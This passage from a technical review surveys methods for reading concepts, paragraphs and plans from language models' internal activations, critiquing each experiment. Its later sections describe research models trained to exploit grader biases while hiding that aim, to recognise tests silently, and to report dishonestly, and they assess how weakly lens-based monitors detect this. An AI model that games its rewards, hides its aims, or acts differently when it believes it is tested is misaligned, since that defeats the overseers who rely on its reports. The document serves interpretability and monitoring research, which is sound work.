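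Gong and colleagues measured how much averaging loses, using 500 words that are single tokens in five open models. Each word therefore already had a Jacobian-lens vector to use as the correct answer. They split each word in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", and averaged the fragments' vectors. Of the 500 word vectors, the one nearest to this average was correct for only 23 to 67 per cent of words, depending on the model. In Gemma-3-12B, the average did worse than the first fragment's vector alone.

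The black-hole prompt also involves two kinds of phrase. "Event horizon" is a phrase the model is about to write, so a reader can check it against the text that follows. "Black hole" is a concept the model is presumably using at that point but may never write. A method that reads phrases could find one kind well and the other poorly, depending on where its directions come from.

### Template lens

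The template lens learns a phrase's direction from text that leads up to the phrase. The original version covers about 12,800 words and phrases. Gong and colleagues built a larger one for open models in four steps:

1. For each phrase, collect 200 passages that stop where the phrase would naturally come next and never mention it. A passage for "black hole" might be "When the core of a very massive star collapses, it can leave behind a".
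2. Run the model on every passage and record the residual-stream vector at the last token.
3. Average the vectors for each phrase, then subtract the average over all phrases. This centring removes whatever the passages have in common.
4. Multiply the result by the inverse of the vectors' covariance matrix, which describes how much the stream varies in each direction.

At a given layer, the direction for phrase w is therefore

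t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

where μ(w) is the phrase's average, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. Taking the inner product of t(w) with a vector amounts to comparing the two after whitening, which rescales the stream so that it varies equally in every direction.

Suppose the average for "black hole" differs from the overall average by (2, 1), and the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Ignoring λ, the direction is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The second number gets more weight because it varies much less between passages, so a difference of 1 in it is stronger evidence of the phrase than a difference of 2 in the first.

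Every vector used to compute μ(w) comes from a position where the phrase is about to begin. The direction therefore describes the internal state of a model that is about to write "black hole", which may differ from its state when it is using the concept to work out something else. Like the tuned lens, the template lens is therefore likely to skip the intermediate concept and show the answer. On the prompt about light and gravity, it would probably favour "event horizon".

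The lens can also find only phrases on its list. Gong and colleagues tested it on 2,400 prompts, each with a known intermediate concept of two to four tokens. A list of 12,800 entries contained the right phrase for 10.8 per cent of the prompts, so they tripled its length, which raised the share to 25.7 per cent. Some of the missing phrases may be due to the source of the entries, the dictionary database WordNet, since over a quarter of the concepts in the prompts are people, fictional characters or organisations.

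When the list did contain the phrase, the template lens placed it in the top ten at some layer for 77 to 91 per cent of prompts. This is a good result for a lens with a suspected bias towards upcoming words. It may understate the lens's accuracy, because Gong and colleagues passed each direction through the average Jacobian before comparing it with the stream. That step suits a vector that might occur in the model, but a whitened direction like (0.5, 4) is a set of weights for reading the stream, so it is more natural to multiply it with the stream directly.

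### Oracle lens

The oracle lens uses one model trained to suggest phrases and another trained to check them, so it doesn't need a fixed list. Gong and colleagues first train a reconstructor, a network that turns the text of a phrase into a direction in the residual stream. They use it to build a dictionary of phrase directions, then break down many of the subject model's vectors into combinations of dictionary entries. They use these combinations to train the oracle, a language model that receives a vector in place of part of its input and writes phrases describing that vector. Finally, they refine the oracle by rewarding phrases from which the original vector can be rebuilt.

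Someone reading a new vector can run the same check. The oracle generates candidate phrases, the reconstructor turns them into directions, and a fit finds the weights that bring their weighted sum closest to the vector. If the weights can't be negative, as in the J-space decomposition, a phrase whose direction points away from the vector gets a weight of zero.

This check matters because a language model can always write something plausible. Patchscopes has the same risk, since it also asks a model to describe an inserted vector. But a good fit can't rule out a phrase that is close but wrong. Suppose the vector is (1, 0), exactly the direction for "black hole", and the oracle proposes only "neutron star", whose direction is (0.8, 0.6). With the best weight, 0.8, the wrong phrase accounts for 64 per cent of the vector's squared length. Someone who saw only that figure would have little reason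 to doubt the phrase. The final stage of training adds another risk because it rewards any phrase that the reconstructor can turn into the right vector, even if a human reader would understand it differently.

There is little direct evidence on accuracy. The oracle from the original research reads Claude Haiku 4.5 and is not public, so Gong and colleagues tested a public version for Qwen3.6-27B that reads only layer 44. They gave it the same 2,400 prompts and allowed ten phrases for each. The intended concept appeared somewhere in the phrases for 2.2 per cent of prompts, with an exact match for 0.4 per cent. Concept Lens scored 1.1 or 2.8 per cent at that layer, depending on which token lens it used. All the methods failed on nearly every prompt, so the comparison doesn't show which is best. In this model, the first tokens of the concepts mostly become readable at layers 50 to 60, so a test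 there would be more informative.

The two lenses differ more clearly in the resources needed to prepare them. Gong and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from trial runs, that preparing the oracle lens for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. For the same model, the template lens takes 20 to 30 hours for 52 layers, plus 1,500 to 2,000 dollars to have another model write the passages. These figures don't include fitting the Jacobian lens.

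### Concept Lens

In Concept Lens, the model under study generates candidate phrases, and a separate step builds a direction for each phrase and compares that direction with the vector. Once a token lens exists, preparation takes about a tenth of an A100-hour on Qwen3.6-27B.

Concept Lens finds candidate phrases at a given layer by taking tokens from the top 100 in the token lens's readout and treating each as the possible start of a phrase. It puts the original prompt and one of these tokens into a new prompt, which states that a model reading the text will think of a concept beginning with that token. The model then continues the phrase, up to four tokens in all. From "black", it might produce "black hole" or "black body". Concept Lens searches high and low ranks in the readout separately, so the top few tokens can't take up the whole search, and it keeps at most 25 phrases per layer.

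Each candidate then goes into a fixed carrier prompt. The prompt asks the model to remember the concept, names it, and continues with an unrelated fact, "The capital of France is Paris." Gong and colleagues read the residual stream at the tokens of that last sentence. The words there are always the same, so any difference between two runs must come from the phrase the model has been told to remember. The phrase's direction at this layer is

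v(C) = Σ α(t) [h(t; C) − μ(t)]

Here h(t; C) is the vector at token t when the phrase is C, μ(t) is the average vector at that token over 300 calibration words, and the weights α(t) add up to 1. Calibration gives more weight to tokens where single-token words produce vectors that agree with their Jacobian-lens vectors.

Because the model reads the phrase in order, "guest house" and "house guest" can give different directions. The method also passes the test that averaging failed, picking out the right vector for at least 98 per cent of the 500 split words in every model. The pieces of "airport" produced a direction much closer to that of the whole word than to those of the other 499.

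The carrier prompt is read at one layer, while the vector under study may come from another. To bridge the gap, Concept Lens looks for a vector at the second layer that has the same average effect on the output, adding a small penalty for length. If J_c and J_s are the lens matrices for the carrier layer and the second layer, it minimises

‖J_s v − J_c v(C)‖² + λ‖v‖²

It then passes this vector and the stream through the lens and measures how closely the directions of the two results agree. It also scores ordinary tokens by direction, so tokens and phrases can be ranked in a single list.

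A template direction comes from the model's state just before a phrase, while a carrier direction comes from its state after it has read the phrase and moved on. The model is unlikely to write "black hole" next in the carrier prompt, so Concept Lens is better suited to concepts the model is representing than to phrases it is about to write. These aren't completely separated, because the calibration favours positions that agree with the Jacobian lens, whose vectors describe a tendency to write a word now or later.

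### R-lens

Concept Lens can use any token lens that applies one matrix per layer. Gong and colleagues ran it with the Jacobian lens and with a variant that Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) described in *R-lens*. The variant is meant to reduce the noise in readouts from early layers. Blank and colleagues suspected that errors build up as derivatives pass backwards through many layers, so they changed only the rules for that pass.

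The problem is easiest to see in one unit of a feed-forward block. Many models apply the function f(z) = z × s(z) there, where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) lies between 0 and 1. At z = −2, the output is −0.24 and the derivative is −0.09. The Jacobian lens multiplies derivatives by whole vectors, and here −0.09 × −2 gives 0.18, which has the wrong sign. The R-lens treats s(z) as a constant, 0.12, and 0.12 × −2 gives the correct −0.24. It also treats the scaling factor in the normalisation as a constant. Where the model multiplies two quantities together, the R-lens halves the derivatives, because ordinary derivatives would count the product twice.

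None of this changes what the model computes. For this reason, the notes to one set of released lenses, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, describe the two lenses as a matched pair that differ only in their gradients. However, the R-lens no longer measures the effect of a small change to the vector, so only an intervention, not a high score, can establish that strengthening the direction would make the word more likely.

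Blank and colleagues ran such a test on 30 multi-step questions. Removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept usually reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian-lens direction. The R-lens also found known concepts more often than the Jacobian lens in all but the smallest models they tried, and its advantage grew with model size. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the Jacobian lens. Both readings were at the word "sushi", so the early one may reflect a simple association between the food and the country, before the model does any work on the question.

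### Finding the phrase and ranking it

The main test ran the 2,400 prompts on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A language model wrote the prompts in pairs from concepts and answers that Gong and colleagues supplied, and no prompt names its intermediate concept. A method succeeded if it ranked the right phrase in the top ten of all tokens and candidates at any layer in the model's middle band. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models.

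| Method | Right phrase among the candidates | Right phrase in the top ten | In the top ten when supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens | 43.5 | 36.6 | 89.0 |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 61.7 | 54.5 | 89.9 |
| Template lens | 25.7 | 21.7 | 74.0 |

For the last column, Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates by hand. Success with the Jacobian lens rose from 37 to 89 per cent, so most failures happen because the search doesn't find the right phrase. The R-lens's advantage nearly disappeared, so it helps mainly by supplying better first tokens, and the later ranking works about equally well with either lens. When given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the phrase exactly in 89.9 per cent of cases.

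The test behind that figure has a weakness. The proposing model reads the original prompt, which describes the concept, so it might find "black hole" from the description alone, without the internal vector. Gong and colleagues checked this by asking for candidates without any first token. The search then found fewer of the right phrases in four of the five models, but still 43 to 71 per cent. In Qwen3.6-27B it did better without the lens, finding 62 per cent compared with 43 per cent with it.

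The ranking step is meant to supply the evidence about the vector, so it should beat a ranking based on text. The researchers compared Concept Lens's score with the likelihood that the model would write the phrase when asked for a concept, using prompts where the search had found the right phrase unaided. Concept Lens put the phrase in the top ten for 85 to 98 per cent of these prompts, compared with 71 to 88 per cent for likelihood. In the two largest models the difference was less than 4 percentage points. Concept Lens could also succeed at any layer in the band, whereas likelihood gave only one ranking. Much of the headline success could therefore come from text that describes the concept well.

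Gong and colleagues ran a better test of the ranking, in which they changed only the vector. The candidates and their directions stayed the same, so any difference in the results could come only from the vector. For each pair of prompts, they merged the two lists of candidates, then scored the merged list against the vector from one prompt or the other, at a single layer. The right phrase was in the top ten candidates for 61 to 88 per cent of prompts with the prompt's own vector, but for only 1 to 11 per cent with the other prompt's vector.

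In the same test, the right phrase came first for only 5 to 13 per cent of prompts with the matching vector. The merged lists held at most 50 phrases, many of them presumably closely related to the right one. A person who read only the top phrase at that layer would usually see a wrong concept, though perhaps one on the right topic.

Gong and colleagues also looked at 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". They counted a pair as separated only if each prompt's vector matched its own concept better than the other. Concept Lens separated between 19 and 26 pairs, depending on the model; guessing would separate about nine. Averaging the token vectors separated 18 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, close to Concept Lens's 22, but only 7 in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B.

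Results can also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. The researchers rewrote 1,518 of the prompts as questions or instructions that ask for only the answer. Across three versions, the right phrase was still in the top ten for 43 to 56 per cent of prompts in Gemma-3-12B, but for only 0.3 to 4 per cent in Qwen3-14B. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the concept under this wording, in which case the empty readouts would be correct. The lens might equally be reading the wrong position. The results fit both explanations, and separating them would require an independent way to tell whether the concept is present.

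Some of the most interesting phrases describe a judgement about the text that doesn't appear in the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one of which contradicted itself. Concept Lens favoured "contradiction between the statements" in the contradictory version and "youngest person" in the consistent one. No list of single tokens could express "contradiction between the statements". In another pair, "humour or irony" ranked third when a remark was sarcastic and 4,930th when it was sincere. But these are selected examples, and the proposer reads the same text, so it could detect the contradiction and suggest the phrase on its own. Evidence that the vector under study also reflects the contradiction therefore has to come from the ranking. A proper test would use a larger set of puzzles and offer the same candidates for both versions.

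### Swapping whole concepts

To test whether the models use these directions, Gong and colleagues edited the residual stream across several layers. They used pairs of prompts that ask for the same property of different things, such as the inventors of two devices the prompts describe. They removed the first concept's direction at the last 12 tokens of the first prompt and added the second concept's direction at the last few tokens. They matched the amount added to how strongly the second concept appeared in its own prompt, rather than tuning it to get the desired answer.

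The table shows the results as percentages of 2,400 trials, averaged over the five models. In a clean swap, the partner's answer entered the top ten and the original answer left it.

| Edit | Partner's answer in top ten | Original answer in top ten | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens, remove and add | 46 | 16 | 40 |
| Concept Lens, add only | 40 | 32 | 28 |
| Concept Lens, remove only | 5 | 36 | 1 |
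| Template lens, remove and add | 16 | 65 | 5 |
| Random direction, add only | 3 | 94 | 1 |

These figures are for directions from the Jacobian lens, and the R-lens gave nearly the same results. The rate of clean swaps ranged from 16 per cent in Qwen3.6-27B to 59 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B. By comparison, Gurnee and colleagues made the new answer the model's first choice in more than half of their trials on Claude models. Reaching the top ten is much easier, so the phrase swaps are clearly weaker, though the models, prompts and edits all differ.

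With removal of the first concept's direction alone, the original answer fell out of the top ten in about two thirds of trials. This suggests that the models were relying on something along that direction, since nothing was added that could push them towards a particular answer. The random control is less helpful here because the researchers tested adding random directions but not removing them. Removing an unrelated concept's direction would show how much of the effect is general damage.

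The template lens's poor result has two possible explanations. Its directions may represent that the model is about to write the phrase, in which case inserting them would do little to a calculation that uses the concept. Alternatively, the whitening may have caused the poor result. In the toy example, the model's vectors for "black hole" differ from the average by (2, 1), but the template direction is (0.5, 4). Adding that direction mostly changes the second number, which hardly ever varies, so the stream takes on values that never occur in the model's normal operation. Repeating the swaps with the plain difference of averages would distinguish between the two explanations.

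The swaps also leave open the objection raised about "spider" and "ant", that a concept's direction might already contain the answer. A model that has just read the name of a device may also represent its inventor, and the carrier prompt would capture both. Gong and colleagues didn't repeat the earlier check of the depths at which the two kinds of swap take effect, and each pair of prompts asks about only one property. Testing one concept's direction on several questions, such as who invented the device and when, would help settle this. If the same edit produced a different correct answer each time, the direction would have to be supplying the concept.

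## Reading paragraphs and whole responses before they are written

Even a readout of phrases covers only a few tokens. Most researchers trying to recover a whole paragraph before a model writes it have used generated text instead of a ranked list of words. Others still read out single words, but at the end of the prompt, to see whether those words reveal anything about the response as a whole.

### Letting the model write out a vector

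Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, use a language model to describe its own internal vectors. A researcher saves a vector from the model's run on the original text, then runs the model on another prompt designed to elicit a description. The saved vector replaces the model's own vector at one position in that prompt. The remaining layers process it, and the model then generates text. The transplants in *Future Lens* worked in much the same way, except that the researchers supplied the tokens between the transplanted vector and the token being predicted.

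Vocabulary projection only scores single tokens. Insertion also uses the model's later layers and can produce a sentence, so it can express relations that a list of words can't, such as who bit whom.

Each generated word depends on the words before it as well as on the inserted vector. If the vector makes the model write "Eiffel", the model can add "Tower in Paris" from its general knowledge. A long description is therefore not much stronger evidence about the vector than a short one.

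The model's general knowledge can also override the information in the vector. Gong and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *Faithful-Patchscopes*, which found that familiar word associations can do this. In a hypothetical case, a vector from a story about a blue banana might lead the model to describe a yellow one. That description would read as fluently as a correct one, so the reader would have no reason to doubt it.

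### Two decoders for the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues extended the method to paragraphs in *Parascopes* (2025). They count a paragraph as planned if information about it can be decoded before the model writes it. This is decodability, the weakest of the three claims set out earlier. They acknowledge that a decoder might infer a plan from correlations when the model has none.

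Their main model was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. It wrote about 10 million paragraphs in response to up to a million writing prompts. The researchers took its residual-stream vectors at the double line break between paragraphs, where the model has processed the prompt and the earlier paragraphs but has not yet written any of the next one.

The continuation decoder starts with a prompt that contains only a start marker and a double line break. The researchers replace the vectors at the line break with the saved ones and let Llama write up to 128 tokens. The method needs no training, and the prompt gives no hint of the topic.

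The other decoder uses a text autoencoder, a network that compresses a passage into one vector and rebuilds the passage from it. Pochinkov and colleagues chose an existing autoencoder called SONAR, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers. They trained a linear map A so that

A x ≈ encode(next paragraph)

where x holds what a selection of Llama's layers added to the stream at the line break. SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into text. A nonlinear map did no better.

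They compared each decoded paragraph with the one Llama had originally written. They measured the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning, and had GPT-4o-mini rate how well the subject and details matched. For the baselines, they gave Llama the almost empty prompt with no saved vector, either alone or followed by the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the original paragraph. For an upper limit, they had Llama write the paragraph again with the full context. The table gives the main results, with a dash where the main text gives no figure.

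| Source of the paragraph | Similarity | Related subject or closer (%) | Basic shared details (%) | Details with supporting facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4 | – | – |
| First 5 tokens | 0.50 | – | 55 | 17 |
| First 10 tokens | – | 51 | – | – |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 43 | 52 | 15 |
| Autoencoder map | 0.55 | 76 | 57 | 3 |
| Full context | 0.82 | 99 | – | 79 |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the vectors hold about as much information as 5 to 10 tokens of the coming paragraph. The amount differs greatly between topic and detail. The autoencoder map identified the subject more often than Llama did from 10 real tokens, but it almost never recovered specific facts. The continuation decoder recovered facts about as often as the five-token baseline. Some of its paragraphs were close to the original, and others were on a different subject.

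The standard for matching subjects was also lenient. Archaeology counted as a match for history, so the 76 per cent includes paragraphs whose exact topic the map did not identify.

The comparison with real tokens is biased in both directions. The continuation decoder receives the vector from Llama's last layer, which already determines the probabilities for the next token. The decoder can therefore get the paragraph's first word almost directly from that vector, so the one-token baseline is a fairer minimum for it than the empty prompt. But Pochinkov and colleagues point out that embeddings can give too much weight to a text's opening words, which would favour the baselines because they start with the real opening. With a different embedding model, the continuation decoder scored 0.33 and the five-token baseline 0.44, a wider gap than in the table.

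A bigger problem is that neighbouring paragraphs usually share a subject. The vector at a line break can contain the subject of the text so far, and a map trained on many examples can learn what sort of paragraph tends to follow. None of the weaker baselines had access to the earlier text. A better control would train the same kind of map on SONAR's vector for the previous paragraph. If that map also found a related subject about 76 per cent of the time, the original result would be little evidence that Llama had prepared the next paragraph in advance. The experiment shows that a map can decode the next paragraph's topic and a few of its details, but not its wording.

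### Which layers and positions carry the topic

To find which layers matter, Pochinkov and colleagues asked a model for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. They saved the vectors at the line break from both versions, then combined the lower layers' vectors from one version with the upper layers' vectors from the other. They moved the boundary between the two up through the model and measured how the generated paragraph changed.

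Changing the source of the first 25 of 42 layers shifted the similarity scores by less than 0.05, while changing layers 25 to 35 shifted them by 0.15 to 0.25. The output layer added a separate jump of about 0.1, which the researchers attribute to its direct effect on the first token. They conclude that the most useful layers lie between 60 and 80 per cent of the model's depth. Llama 3.2 3B has only 28 layers, so these results must come from another model, probably Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 and appears in the next experiment.

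This test shows which layers hold the topic when the model is about to write about it, but it used only one pair of topics. The prompt also named the topic and its place in the response, so the model only had to retrieve the topic from the instructions, which is much easier than deciding what a paragraph should say.

The next experiment applied the continuation decoder to Gemma 2 9B at each token within ten positions of the line break. Across 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Pochinkov and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that the model forms its plan for a paragraph only when it reaches that paragraph.

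However, the decoder may be unable to detect an earlier plan. It makes the model continue from the inserted vector, and the natural continuation from the middle of a paragraph is the rest of that paragraph, even if the model already represents the next topic. The low score before the break therefore reflects what the model would write next, and does not rule out that the model already represented what comes after that.

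### Outlines of a whole response

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the entire response from Llama's internal states at the line break after the prompt, before it had written anything. A larger Llama model summarised each finished response in four or five bullet points. The researchers encoded these outlines with SONAR and trained a linear map to predict the resulting vectors.

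The decoded outlines had at least a minor subject match in 61 per cent of cases and at least a moderate one in 54 per cent. Only 24 per cent shared even basic details with the real text, compared with more than half of the decoded paragraphs.

Even the subject matches are weak evidence of planning. The writing prompts gave a title and a list of topics, so anyone could have named the subject from the prompt alone. The map still failed to match the subject in about four out of ten cases, which suggests that it missed information the model must have had.

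The researchers suggest that a model of this size either doesn't plan whole responses or doesn't represent the plan in a form that a linear map can extract. They lean towards the first explanation, citing the experiments on layers and positions. But those experiments tested single paragraphs, and at least some of them used a different model. SONAR may also be a poor target, since its designers built it for sentences and an outline contains several separate points. One could check this by encoding the real outlines, decoding them and counting how many details survive.

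No experiment on paragraphs or outlines tested whether Llama uses the decoded information in the original context, where it can also attend to the prompt and everything it has already written. Inserting the vectors into an empty prompt shows that they can influence a paragraph when the model has no other context.

### Words that appear before the response

The Jacobian lens can show which single words the model represents before it starts to answer, but it can't produce a paragraph. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a user reports taking Tylenol, 1,000 milligrams in one version of the prompt and 8,000 in the other, and adds that the pain has gone. While the model was still reading that sentence, the readout included "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. In the base model, which hadn't yet been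 trained as an assistant, the words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

These words assess the prompt, though they might also anticipate a warning in the reply. A related test suggests that the reply doesn't depend on them. In nine prompts, the user mentioned a bereavement in passing while asking a practical question. As the models processed the message, words of sympathy appeared more in the trained assistant's readouts than in the base model's, but both models went on to offer condolences. The base model seems to have formed its sympathetic response later.

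A readout can also suggest a response that the model doesn't give. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then made it start its answer with the option it had rejected. "BUT" immediately became prominent in the readout, which suggested that the model would object. In 88 per cent of cases, however, it argued for the option it had been given.

Some words reflect the model's training more than the current prompt. The researchers tested a model trained to raise its scores by exploiting known biases in the systems that grade its answers, and to hide this aim. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without this training, and the logit lens didn't show them in the trained model. The words give no information about the answer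 to the question, but they are a sign of a lasting disposition, which may be more useful to an auditor than the next paragraph. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor usually wouldn't.

One experiment tested whether the model uses words of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then gave it uninterrupted tasks that invited a dishonest report. After the training, words such as "honestly" and "truth" were more common in the readouts near the end of the prompt, and the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they ablated the lens vectors for 176 such words in the trained model, the score rose to 0.22. The same ablation didn't change the original model's score of 0.25. So the trained model's honesty depended largely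 on these directions, although the directions don't specify what the report will say.

### Counting danger words

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) compare models using a score computed from Jacobian lens readouts at the last token before the response. They take the top 100 words at every layer, count how many belong to a fixed list of 170 safety words, including "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot", and add up the counts across layers.

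They collected these totals for 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher total than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if the harmful requests have totals of 500, 400 and 60 and the harmless ones have 100 and 50, the harmful request has the higher total in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing at random would give 0.5.

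The researchers then compared each model's score with its behaviour. They used an automatic grader to judge how many responses to the harmful requests were harmful, and a text search to count refusals.

| Model | AUC | Harmful responses (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2 | 95.8 |
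| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4 | 0.0 |

The AUC measures how well the readout separates two kinds of prompt, not how accurately it predicts a response. The researchers compared readouts with behaviour only at the level of whole models. Four models have almost the same AUC, but their rates of harmful responses range from 2.2 to 34.5 per cent. Grading errors may explain some of that range. The model with extra safety training usually states that a request is illegal and then offers an alternative, and the grader may misclassify this longer answer as harmful advice.

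A high score could mean that the model has judged the request to be dangerous, that it is about to refuse, or both. Prosvirnin and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of whether the model recognises danger, but the list also contains words that typically open a refusal, such as "cannot" and "apologize", and the count includes the late layers, where the lens mostly shows the next token.

This matters most for the model with its refusal direction removed, which the researchers conclude barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The model might still represent a request's harmfulness but no longer prepare to refuse it. The researchers cite earlier work showing that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. Counting the two kinds of word separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

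The main results also include no simpler baseline, such as the logit lens, a probe, or a text classifier given only the prompt. The two sets of prompts come from different benchmarks and may differ in length and style, so a text classifier might separate them just as well.

The researchers propose using the method to screen compressed models, whose weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. They subtract a similar score for compliance words from the safety score and look for a drop after compression. With 4-bit weights, this combined measure fell for the ordinary Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, but their rates of harmful responses didn't rise. The rate went from 20.4 to 18.8 per cent for the smallest model, stayed at 4.8 per cent for the middle one, and went from 6.7 to 5.4 per cent for the largest. The experiments don't show whether the drop in the measure is an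 early sign of a weakness that other attacks would expose or a false alarm.

### Predicting whether a model thinks it is being tested

A more demanding test compares the readout with what the model does on the same prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer when it recognises that it is being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The researchers can then try to predict whether each response will contain the symbol.

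The label works largely as intended. On one set of harmful requests, the model included § in 5 per cent of its answers. This rose to 94 per cent when the system prompt described an evaluation and fell to zero when the prompt ruled one out. When the prompt says neither, the model mostly responds to the format of the question, and it includes § in nearly all its answers to multiple-choice exams.

The Jacobian lens worked best at the last token before the model began to reason. The researchers summed the lens's probabilities for words about evaluation and for words about real use, such as "customer", then compared the two sums on a logarithmic scale and averaged the result over the middle layers. The table gives AUCs for the best version of each method. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an inserted vector, much as in Patchscopes.

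| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| Harmful requests with test cues (EvalAwareBench) | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Agent tasks with test cues (Triggers) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The lens has the highest median, but Donnelly and colleagues tried 22 ways of scoring it and picked the best using the same prompts they report results on. A version that used only "fictional" and "simulation", two words from the original research on the lens, had a median of 0.531. Donnelly and colleagues also scored 12 directions unrelated to evaluation in the same way as the probes. The 95th percentile of these scores had a median of 0.692 across the four sets of prompts. The best probe falls below that level and the lens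 only just exceeds it. If all 22 scores were useless and independent, at least one would exceed a 95th percentile about 68 per cent of the time. The real scores overlap heavily, so the chance is lower, but it is still high enough to make the lens's small margin over 0.692 unconvincing.

A baseline that used only the first word of the prompt did better on the reasoning problems. Those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

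Even taken at face value, 0.717 is too low for a reliable monitor. If the scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the responses without the symbol would catch only about 20 per cent of the responses with it.

The study tested whether the readout contains the model's assessment of the prompt, not whether it contains § itself, because the study deliberately withheld the symbol's new meaning from every method. Some of the apparent errors may not be errors. The model reasons before it answers and may recognise a test only during that reasoning, in which case a low score beforehand would be correct. But the scores didn't improve as the reasoning went on, and at most later points the lens was close to chance.

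### When the readout is empty

A model may have a plan that none of these methods finds. Earlier experiments showed that a model can keep track of a line's length without any number appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues give several reasons to expect that other kinds of content can also be missing from the readout, and most of those reasons are stronger for long plans.

The lens reads only single tokens, so a monitor that counts words from a fixed list could miss a concept such as "prompt injection", a hidden instruction in a document. The list may also leave out simple words. In a second test of the reflection training on Haiku, the training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablating 63 ethics words raised it only to 0.23. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the effect depends on words outside their list or on changes the lens can't detect.

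The lens can't show how concepts relate, which is a particular problem for reading outlines because an outline depends largely on order. A readout with "causes", "costs" and "remedies" would look the same whichever topic came first in the plan. A plan could also be in one of the readouts that people can't interpret.

The hardest limit to work around is that models do some tasks without the representations the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues think a model needs those representations when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context calls for, but not when the processing is automatic. They can't predict whether a new task will need them. Moving from an introduction to a first example might be automatic for a model that has seen millions of essays, and writing insecure code might be automatic for a model that acquired the habit in training.

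Most of these readouts also cover only one position. Pochinkov and colleagues note that a plan may be spread over many tokens, so that no single vector contains it. Before treating an empty readout as evidence that the model has no plan, researchers would want to show that the same method, at the same position, finds a plan of the same kind when the model is known to have one. They can construct such cases for rhymes and two-step questions, but nobody has yet established independently when a model has an outline of its response.
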